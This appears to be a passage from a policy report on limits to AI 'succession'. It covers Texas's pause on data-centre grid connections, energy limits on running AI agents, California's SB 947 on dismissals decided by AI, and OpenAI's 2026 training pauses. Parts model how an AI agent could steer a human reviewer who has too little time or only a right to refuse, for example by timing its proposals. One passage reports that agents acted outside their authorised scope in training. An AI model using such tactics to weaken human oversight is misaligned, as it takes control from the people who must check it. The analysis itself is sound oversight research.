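Even so, Proxy IQ probably shifts more influence to a machine than SKAI or Diella does. Its recommendations feed into votes at thousands of companies, and managers need another source of recommendations now that the advisers are gone. JPMorgan is one shareholder among many in each company, so its votes decide only close contests, but there should be some of those across 3,000 meetings. SKAI has one vote on one board and has apparently not changed a result. Diella could have more influence than either if it really awarded Albania's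 public contracts and officials had to accept its choices, because each award would decide who gets the money.

Laws that bar AI from company office, like Kazakhstan's or the one proposed in Ohio, would not affect Proxy IQ, because it holds no office. A legislature that wanted to limit Proxy IQ's influence would have to regulate how portfolio managers use its advice, perhaps by requiring them to give their own reasons for contested votes.

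## Texas's pause on connecting data centres to the grid

AI systems such as Proxy IQ, Luna, SKAI and Diella run in data centres, the largest of which can draw as much power as a city. In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, paused new data centre connections to the state's main grid.

Abbott's pause is a *permission ceiling*, a decision about who may connect to the grid. A *physical ceiling* is the amount of electricity that power stations and transmission lines can deliver. Raising a physical ceiling takes years, but an official can remove a permission ceiling with a letter. The energy limit on AI succession could be of either kind.

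### Abbott's order

On 3 August Governor Abbott told Texas's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission, and the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data centre project waiting to connect. No project could move forward until they had finished, and they had to refuse any project that did not comply. Requests before ERCOT totalled about 474 gigawatts (GW), 90% of it for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Demand on the grid has never exceeded about 91 GW, a record set on 22 July, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

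The audit collects information on each project's tax breaks, expected power and water use, and plans for generating its own electricity and dealing with noise and traffic. It also covers who owns and controls the project. If an AI agent ran the developer internally, the developer's response would name the shareholders and might not mention the agent.

The same day, ERCOT withheld the project classifications it had been about to send utilities for Batch Zero, its first study of all large users together. Batch Zero is meant to share out the power that the transmission lines can reliably carry. A project may get all the power it asked for, get part of it, or have to wait for a later batch, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). ERCOT also stopped switching on new data centres of at least 75 megawatts (MW), or 0.075 gigawatts.

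The order had two large gaps. It did not cover the roughly 50 Texas counties, including El Paso, that lie outside ERCOT's grid. Sites that generate all their own power and never join the grid were probably not covered either, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Critics on both sides thought the order was weak. The campaign group Public Citizen found it so vague as to be meaningless, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called it "all hat and no cattle". But the threat of refusal got firms to respond. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that before the order, only 28 of 377 data centre firms had replied to the commission's survey about water and power. By 3 December, 95% of the audited projects had responded.

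### The second pause

A site that burns gas to make its own electricity does not need to connect to ERCOT's grid, but it does need an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. On 21 September Abbott told the agency to halt permits for data centres as well until ERCOT had completed its audit. This mostly closed the main way round his August order, but Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants send in paper, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story syndicated in La Nación.

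The second pause lasted eight weeks. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on local communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. The first permit seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site.

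The grid pause had not ended, although some news reports then said that Texas had lifted its freeze. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign, as of 28 November, that ERCOT or the utility commission had lifted the pause. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and take it to the commission on 17 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and that only six had said they might agree.

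Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She wants a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules, but has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. If she is right, her veto won't apply to projects that Abbott's officials permit before she takes office.

Other places have used the same kind of veto. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused some environmental approvals for data centres of 50 MW or more while the state writes new rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Developers there were asking for more than 12 GW. Like Abbott's, this pause is temporary. The town of Groton, Connecticut, went further and banned data centres larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans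 and Moratoriums*. The ban applies only in Groton, so a developer can try another town.

### How much of the queue is real

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity use. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, which is an average draw of about 108 GW. The data centres in ERCOT's queue have asked for about 427 GW, about four times that projected worldwide average.

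Most of those requests will therefore come to nothing, whoever is governor. Developers often ask for power in several places for what will be one building, and a 2025 Texas law makes them disclose such duplicates. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." ERCOT's own sorting, which it sent out in September despite the pause, is more informative:

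- 204 projects with 66.4 GW are provisionally in the top tier.
- 158 projects with 127.9 GW are in a second tier, which will have to compete for whatever capacity the study finds.
- 373 projects with 302.2 GW are out of Batch Zero altogether and must wait for a later study.

The three groups add up to more than 474 GW, presumably because ERCOT counted them at a different date.

Running constantly, even the top tier would use about 580 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024. Its power draw would be nearly three-quarters of the highest demand Texas has ever met. Physical limits would therefore have kept most of the queue from connecting even if Abbott had not.

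The pause matters more for projects that were close to being connected. Analysts at BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Sonal Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). These projects already faced a wait of years. ERCOT had planned to submit the last report of its Batch Zero work by June 2027, according to Willkie's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), and any new transmission lines would come after that. In August, ERCOT expected the audit to take several months but less than nine, which would lengthen the wait.

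Sites already running are much smaller than the queue suggests. One of the largest is the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI. According to Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, Oracle said in September that six of the campus's eight buildings had been delivered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts their capacity at 618 MW. ERCOT's top tier is about 107 times that capacity.

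### Whose power goes off first

A 2025 Texas law also governs what happens to large users when the grid runs short. During a winter storm in February 2021, millions of households lost power for days while nearby industrial plants kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat, and that its intent was to stop large users "drinking the milkshake" of all other customers.

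The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to have a way to cut off a large user, including any switching equipment needed, before connecting that user to the grid. In the worst emergencies, when utilities have to black out some customers to save the grid, this lets them cut off data centres as well as homes. The rule covers only users who connected after 2025 and exempts critical industrial plants and gas facilities.

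ERCOT can also act a little earlier. Once it has used up nearly all the emergency reserves it can buy, it can require that large users with enough backup generation either run it or cut their consumption. The law also creates a service that pays large users to cut demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

This gives people a way to cut grid power to a data centre running AI agents, which matters for the succession debate. But the statute lets utilities do this only in a shortage, not because of what the agents are doing. A data centre with backup generators can also keep computing after it is disconnected, and one that never joined the grid can't be cut off this way.

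### How many agents a gigawatt can run

Judging how tightly electricity limits AI systems requires a rough estimate of how many agents a site can support. This depends on the site's power, the power each accelerator (a chip designed for AI, such as those made by Nvidia) needs, and the number of agents one accelerator can run at once.

The power needed per accelerator is fairly well known. Nvidia's GB200 rack, the type installed at Abilene, holds 72 accelerators and draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts each. Adding a fifth for cooling and other losses brings this to about 2 kilowatts, so a 1-gigawatt site could power about 500,000 accelerators.

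The number of agents per accelerator is much less certain. In public benchmarks, Nvidia's recent racks generate a few thousand tokens (short pieces of words) a second per accelerator when running DeepSeek-R1, a large model that anyone can download. An accelerator generating 2,000 tokens a second could run 40 agents that each write 50 a second. The real number is probably far lower, because agents keep rereading long documents and code, and the best models may be larger than DeepSeek-R1. The table therefore also shows results for 10 agents per accelerator (the middle column, which is a guess) and for one.

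| Site | Accelerators | 1 agent each | 10 agents each | 40 agents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, six buildings (618 MW) | 309,000 | 0.3 million | 3 million | 12 million |
| A 1 GW site | 500,000 | 0.5 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| ERCOT's top tier (66.4 GW) | 33 million | 33 million | 330 million | 1.3 billion |

The last row assumes that all of the top tier's power goes to AI agents, but some of it is for cryptocurrency mines, factories and ordinary websites, and many AI chips train new models instead of running agents. On the other hand, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 2,000 words a minute and can run day and night, so one agent may do more work than one person, at least at tasks it can do well.

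These numbers will rise as chips and software improve. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy efficient each year. Better software adds to this, so a doubling every year is also plausible. Starting from 5 million agents, a 1 GW site could run:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 5 million |
| 40% | 14 million | 27 million |
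| 100% | 40 million | 160 million |

Software gains can reach chips that are already running, but a site benefits from better chips only after its owner has bought and installed them. Companies may also use the gains to run bigger models that think for longer, in which case the number of agents would barely rise, though each would be more capable. At first, the uncertainty about how many agents each accelerator can run also matters more than the yearly gains. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, and chips improving by 40% a year would take 11 years to make up that difference.

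### The case that energy blocks succession

About 3.5 billion people have jobs. Running one AI agent for each of them, at 10 agents per accelerator, would take 700 GW, which is roughly a fifth of the electricity the world now generates and more than six times what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2030. At one agent per accelerator, it would take about twice the world's entire supply. Agents can work day and night, so fewer might be enough, but even a quarter as many, at 10 per accelerator, would need more power than the IEA projects for 2030. Machines could not take over most human work until someone built the power stations and transmission lines to supply them.

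Power on this scale is also hard to hide. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* concluded from satellite images that SpaceX had begun installing gas turbines at Starbase before it had a permit. A government could look for turbines, transformers, cooling equipment and gas pipelines to find where large numbers of agents were running. It could then stop them by cutting off their power, without having to understand the software.

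This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover of most work, but it would be weak against a slow one because there are at least three ways to loosen the limit.

Efficiency is the most important of them. If a government refused all new connections, the number of agents on its existing sites would still grow by about 40% a year, provided chips keep improving at their recent pace and owners replace old ones. At 10 agents per accelerator, each agent uses 200 watts, ten times the 20 watts Sutton's new company is aiming for. If the company succeeds, 1 GW could run 50 million agents, and they would be easier to hide, since a hundred of them would draw no more power than an electric kettle.

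Companies can also generate their own power. According to Cleanview, which sells data about the industry, Texas has already issued permits for 24 GW of gas plants that would supply data centres directly, more than a quarter of the capacity of the gas plants operating in the state. Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI near Abilene, and a partner is building a gas plant on the site to power it. Chevron has a 20-year contract to sell Microsoft 2.67 GW from a plant that does not yet have its air permit.

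But a company that owns its power plant still needs permits from officials. About an hour south of Dallas, the developer Nexus is building a campus where Anthropic has signed four leases. The campus will have no connection to any utility and needs 1.6 GW, but Nexus has a permit for only about 490 MW. Nexus has applied for a larger permit, but Cleanview doesn't see how it could arrive before Abbott leaves office. If Hinojosa then stops issuing permits, Nexus could finish the buildings without enough power to run them. Only about 3 GW of the 24 GW is running or under construction, and the rest still needs a developer or a customer. The plants will also need people to build and maintain them.

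A company could get round a Texan or American refusal by building its data centre in another country. An AI agent running in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners announced plans in 2025 for a 1 GW site, can run a shop in San Francisco as easily as one in Abilene can. This weakens the permission ceiling, because a ban by one government sends the business to another country. It does much less to the physical ceiling, since other countries are short of spare power too. A company that moved American chips abroad might also still need an export licence from Washington.

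Energy therefore seems likely to delay a wholesale replacement of human workers by years, perhaps by decades if efficiency gains slow. It could block succession for good only if efficiency stopped improving, or if nearly every government with power to spare refused to sell it.

### Deciding takes less power than working

Deciding which work goes ahead takes far less computing than doing it. The United States has about six million companies with employees. Running one agent manager for each of them would take 1.2 GW at 10 agents per accelerator, or 12 GW even at one agent per accelerator. For comparison, Texas approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres within a few days in November.

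Such managers might perform badly, as Luna's egg-ordering colleague in Stockholm shows, and a good one might need many agents at once. But an electricity shortage would not prevent companies from using them. If computing power were scarce, companies would reserve it for its most valuable uses, and one agent that chooses a firm's suppliers is probably worth more than a thousand that draft its emails. A shortage could therefore slow the replacement of office workers but do little to stop agents from taking over their managers' decisions.

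Companies and the state currently control the projects in Texas. Nexus chose to build the campus south of Dallas. Google guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus get a $15 billion loan led by Morgan Stanley. The state can refuse the air permit. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI system made any of these decisions, though one may have drafted some of the paperwork. An official who refuses a permit can block a building, but the AI agents that would have run there may run on someone else's chips instead, and the official has no say over their decisions.

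### Machines as rival customers

An electricity shortage could also hurt people directly, because data centre operators can often afford to pay more for power than households can. Suppose an accelerator rents for $3 an hour and uses 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 20 cents, about 7% of the rent. If the price tripled, running the accelerator would cost 40 cents more an hour, which its owner could probably absorb. The bill for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would rise from $100 to $300.

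There are signs of this kind of pressure in Abilene, where Kern reports that rents have risen by nearly 50%, though the likely cause is construction workers needing housing rather than competition for electricity. Texan politicians have also seen the risk. This summer Abbott told the utility commission to make data centres pay for their own electric infrastructure and to ensure that connecting them lowers residents' bills. A standard contract that the commission's staff proposed in November would charge large users the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid, but households could still face higher power prices if data centres bought up most of the supply.

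The emergency rules put households on a more equal footing with data centres, but only during the hours when the grid is close to collapse. For the rest of the year, Texas relies mostly on price, and a household cannot outbid a data centre. Today the bidders are companies, whose directors can decide how much electricity to buy and answer to shareholders and regulators for that decision. If AI systems had the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, they could bid for power with their own money. The energy limit would then make electricity more expensive for people without taking any decision away from a machine.

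## California's ban on dismissals decided by AI alone

From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 947, on 30 September 2026, and its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, calls it the No Robo Bosses Act. Unlike the Texas pause, the law applies directly to decisions made by software, but it covers only discipline and dismissal.

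Many managers already use such software. In a 2025 OECD survey, 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for managing workers by algorithm, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

### What an employer must do

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers any "automated decision system", meaning a computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people. Attendance trackers and AI agents can both qualify, but spam filters, calculators and databases don't. The law binds public and private employers of any size but protects only employees, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026). It therefore doesn't protect a driver who works through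 an app as a contractor.

The employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the system. If the system's output is only one consideration among several, the law requires no review. If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer relies on the output alone, the decision is illegal. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* overstates the ban by reporting that employers may not rely on AI to decide to fire someone.

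To corroborate a decision, the reviewer must find support for it in the data the system used or in other material, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds no support, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer can still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

An employer that relied primarily on a system must also give the employee a written notice with the decision. In the notice, the employer must disclose this reliance, confirm that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

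The review duty is weakest in letting the reviewer use the same data as the system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a company whose AI cameras in delivery vans penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer could corroborate a warning from the log of sharp braking, although only the video would show who was at fault. The June draft that the committee analysed required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final law does not.

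The other weakness is that the law does not define "primarily". An employer that wants to avoid the review and the notice can claim that it relied primarily on the manager's own judgement.

Andon Labs would probably have met the new standard when it dismissed a worker on Luna's recommendation, if its staff checked the 17 late arrivals against the schedule and sent the notice. The law would not affect the phone rules Luna wrote, the shifts it cancelled or the students it refused to interview, because the review duty doesn't cover hiring, pay or scheduling. The law also lets an agent propose a dismissal, so the human's only role is to stop it.

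### Enforcement

California's Labor Commissioner can investigate complaints, issue citations and sue employers, and public prosecutors can also sue. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The commissioner can also order remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

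Workers cannot sue under the law directly. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers removed this right while revising the bill and made enforcement by the commissioner optional instead of mandatory. Employees may still try to bring claims under a separate statute that lets them enforce the labour code on the state's behalf, according to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026).

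Once someone has shown that a system was part of the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But a worker usually learns about the system from the notice, and an employer sends the notice only if it accepts that it relied primarily on the system. Workers whose employers wrongly deny this may therefore never learn that they have grounds to complain.

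A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and gives workers other protections from algorithmic management. Some aviation and defence work is also exempt. The federal government threatens the law too, having tried to curb state AI rules with proposed legislation, lawsuits and the prospect of withholding funds, according to Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions*.

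### The bill Newsom vetoed

Newsom had vetoed a broader version, SB 7, in October 2025. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), it would have applied to contractors as well as employees and covered "deactivation", the gig-work equivalent of dismissal. Employers would have had to tell workers at least 30 days before introducing a system that affected their pay, hours, tasks or promotion, keep a list of every system in use, and tell job applicants about any system used in hiring. The bill would also have banned systems that judged workers mainly by customer ratings.

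Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and thought that customer ratings could help employers reward good workers. The 2026 law drops the advance notices, the list and the rule on ratings.

The two bills differ less on human review. The 2025 bill would have required the reviewer to gather any other relevant information, but it would not have forbidden the employer to act on a recommendation the reviewer found to be wrong. The 2026 law forbids this but lets the reviewer rely on the system's own data. Under either, an employer could have treated the review as a formality.

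A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still strongly opposed the final version of the law, warning of costly lawsuits against even the smallest employers and arguing that it would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The unions and their allies cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide with no human input. The survey isn't reliable enough to estimate how common this is, but it suggests that at least some managers already do what the law prohibits.

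### Human review in European law

The European Union has had a similar rule since 2018. Article 22 of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers job applications and loans as well as dismissals. The rule exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

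European judges have already considered how much human involvement is enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had shut down for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human involvement little more than symbolic. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A California judge deciding what "primarily" means could learn from both cases.

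Europe's penalties are also much larger than California's. A company that violates Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide on promotions and dismissals. Under Article 14, makers must build these systems so that a person can understand the output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Employers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, five months after California's law takes effect, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

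### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

One reason to require a human veto is that the human will catch the machine's errors. The other is that people value deciding and being judged by a person, which is the case for keeping a veto by choice. Only the first can be tested by counting errors. McNerney used both in the same statement, complaining of AI's "errors, bias, and misjudgments" and insisting that AI remain a tool that humans control.

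In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists' judgment. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system, which they made suggest the wrong category for 12 of the scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers planted the errors, the study doesn't show how often AI gives bad advice.

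People who review an AI's advice can be less accurate when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and were less accurate than those with the weaker one. Employers who buy the best software should therefore expect their reviewers to pay less attention.

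The most comprehensive evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt performance when the AI was better. If AI keeps improving at judging employees, reducing errors will become a reason to remove the human.

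Some studies have found more favorable results for human reviewers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), using a scenario about whether to keep teachers in their jobs. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, even when other information contradicted it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better.

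Human review may work well for dismissals because a supervisor often knows things that the system doesn't. An attendance record shows that a packer was late nine times in a month but not that her son was in hospital. The California law allows a reviewer to look for such information but does not require it.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, is the best-known critic of such laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. He also argues that the policies make matters worse because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame for its mistakes. He proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice, and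 that the public then approve or reject it.

California's law fits Green's description uncomfortably well. It requires no evidence that reviewers can spot a bad recommendation, and its notice tells the dismissed worker that a human corroborated the output, which the employer may later quote in court. But Green designed his remedy for public agencies, which answer to voters, and it is hard to see who would hold a public review of a furniture warehouse's software. Also, even a poor reviewer gives the worker a named person to argue with, which she would not have if the system decided alone.

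### What people give up to decide for themselves

For *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz ran a laboratory experiment to measure how much people value the right to make a decision. They paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". The principal started with the right to choose a project and could delegate that right to the agent. Whoever chose the project could put in effort to make it more likely to succeed.

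Each principal first stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before delegating the decision. At that level she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, and each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. The researchers later had her put a price on the same two gambles with no decision rights attached. If she cared only about money, she should have priced them equally. On average, principals valued the delegation gamble about 17% more, so they had given up roughly that much to stay in charge.

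The result supports Amodei's view that people want to decide even at some loss of efficiency, but it also indicates how much loss they will accept. A manager with the average preference would keep a decision that AI could improve by 10% and hand over one that it could improve by 30%. Managers would then give up a voluntary veto as AI got better, whereas a legal veto would last at least until lawmakers repealed it. The laboratory stakes were small, and people may value the right to run a country or a family firm far more.

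Research suggests that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they have even a little control over its forecasts. For *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid participants to predict students' test scores and offered them a statistical model's forecasts. About a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In another experiment, limiting the adjustment to 2 points hardly changed how many people chose the model. A person who feels in charge after changing a forecast by 2 points may also feel in charge after pressing "approve".

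However, the California law protects the person being judged, and managers' wish to decide doesn't help her. Evidence on whether people prefer to be judged by a human is mixed. In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), an online experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to decide how to redistribute money among them, but they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), a series of ten studies by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, found that people were less pleased by good news, such as an acceptance, when it came from an algorithm rather than a human. The difference was smaller for bad news.

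A dismissal is very bad news, so these findings offer little support for the idea that a human signature makes it easier to bear. A better argument for requiring a human decision is that the worker can explain herself to someone who is free to change it. Article 22 guarantees her a hearing in some cases, but California's law only gives her a contact for more information after the employer has decided.

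### A reviewer with 40 hours

Even a skilled and willing reviewer needs time. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models a superior who has the right to decide but can find out which project is best only with effort. If she does not find out, she does best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes, as long as their interests overlap enough for his choice to be better than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, the paper's term for effective control.

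Suppose a delivery company's AI system proposes 1,000 written warnings a week, and one reviewer has 40 hours to check them. At 30 minutes a case, she can check 80, or 8%. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the chance that the superior learns enough to decide for herself and *e* is the chance that the subordinate knows which project is best. If *E* is 0.08 and *e* is 1, because the system always has a proposal ready, the system decides 92% of the cases.

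If 50 of the 1,000 warnings are wrong and the reviewer picks her cases at random, she sees about four of the wrong ones. Even if she catches all four, the other 46 go through. If she resisted bad advice only as well as the least experienced radiologists did, she would catch one. Checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours and need more than 12 full-time reviewers. If she did it alone, she would have 2.4 minutes per case. Engineers who review code written by AI have the same problem.

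Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in having an overloaded boss, because a subordinate who expects little interference has more reason to look for good projects. An AI agent doesn't need that incentive, so most of the benefit disappears, but the boss still loses control.

The law does forbid the company to issue the other 920 warnings unread if it relied primarily on the system. At an assumed $60 an hour, skipping those reviews would save $27,600 but risk $460,000 in penalties, at $500 per warning. Skipping them saves money only if the chance of a penalty is below 6% per warning, which is quite possible when most workers do not know that software was involved. A company could also try to avoid the risk by giving each case its 2.4 minutes. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think rubber-stamping will not satisfy the law, and once it was clear that the system had been used, the company would have to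 prove it had complied. But a signed record of each short review might be enough, because the law does not say how long or thorough a review must be.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Giving reviewers time is not enough, because whoever writes the proposal can use their fear of what happens if they reject it. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), using a model in which officials propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject.

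Suppose the head of a warehouse wants to cut 50 jobs, but the AI system that drafts the plan aims to reduce costs and would cut 100. If she rejects the plan, the company will go ahead with 20 cuts it has already decided on. She dislikes cutting too many jobs as much as cutting too few, so she will accept any number up to 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is. The system proposes 80 and she approves it, although she has read the whole plan and has a full right to refuse.

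The outcome depends on what happens if she refuses:

| Cuts if she refuses | Largest plan she accepts |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 |

In the last case a refusal means no cuts at all, perhaps because the old plan has lapsed, and the system gets everything it aimed for. Her veto gives her less influence when refusing would have worse consequences. An agent that also runs the schedule and the budget could make those consequences worse without anyone noticing, for instance by delivering its plan the day before a loan falls due. If she could amend the plan, she would change the number to 50. The right to amend a proposal therefore gives a person much more control than the right to reject it, but California's law requires neither an amendment nor a search for alternatives to dismissal.

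The two models can be combined. Suppose similar plans arrive from many warehouses and she reads only some of them. A system that always proposes 100 gets 100 when she doesn't read the plan and 20 when she does. If she reads 8% of the plans, it gets 93.6 on average, more than the 80 it could get by proposing a plan she would accept. Proposing 80 is better for the system only if she reads more than a quarter of the plans. So she can restrain the system without reading everything, provided that it accounts for the risk of refusal and cannot predict which plans she will read.

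Reviewing cases one at a time can also miss a pattern visible only across the whole list. Meta employees complained that the company's AI tools disproportionately picked people for layoffs who had taken medical leave, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. Nobody seems to have proved this, but if it were true, a reviewer could find something in each person's file to corroborate the choice without seeing the colleagues with similar files whom the tool had left off the list. A companion law, SB 951, will require notices of mass layoffs caused by automation to list the jobs affected and the type of technology, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The law does not require employers to explain how they chose whom to lay off.

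### When the veto is real

A legal veto gives a reviewer effective control when she has time to study the case, can learn things the system did not supply, and can refuse without making matters worse for herself. The owner of a small bakery who gets one recommendation a year to dismiss someone she works beside meets all three conditions, and California's law requires only that she think briefly about a decision she would probably have made anyway. A reviewer with 1,000 warnings a week meets none of them, so her approval is a formality unless the employer hires more reviewers or lets the system propose fewer cases. The law is therefore likely to work best where reviewers handle few cases, which is where it matters least for succession.

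An employer could find out whether its reviewer actually checks the AI's recommendations by slipping in some that are known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops, much as airports project images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. The refusal rate is a poor guide, because a low rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading. California could have required such tests, or made the notice state how many minutes the reviewer spent on the case. Either would be cheap and would give the Labor Commissioner better evidence than a signature.

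## OpenAI's training pauses and shelved model in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training runs and internal use of its best models, and cancelled a flagship model weeks before its planned launch. No law or regulator forced it to. These decisions were much larger in scale than those under California's law, which lets a reviewer stop an AI system's proposal for one worker at a time. Most of them came after AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during training or testing, and the others came after tests had raised doubts about an unreleased model.

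| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its best models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, restarting job by job | Work without those tools |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs and customers' use |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
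| Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Released products, apparently |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, from 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Sol |

### The August pauses

OpenAI had already done something similar on a small scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff using a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

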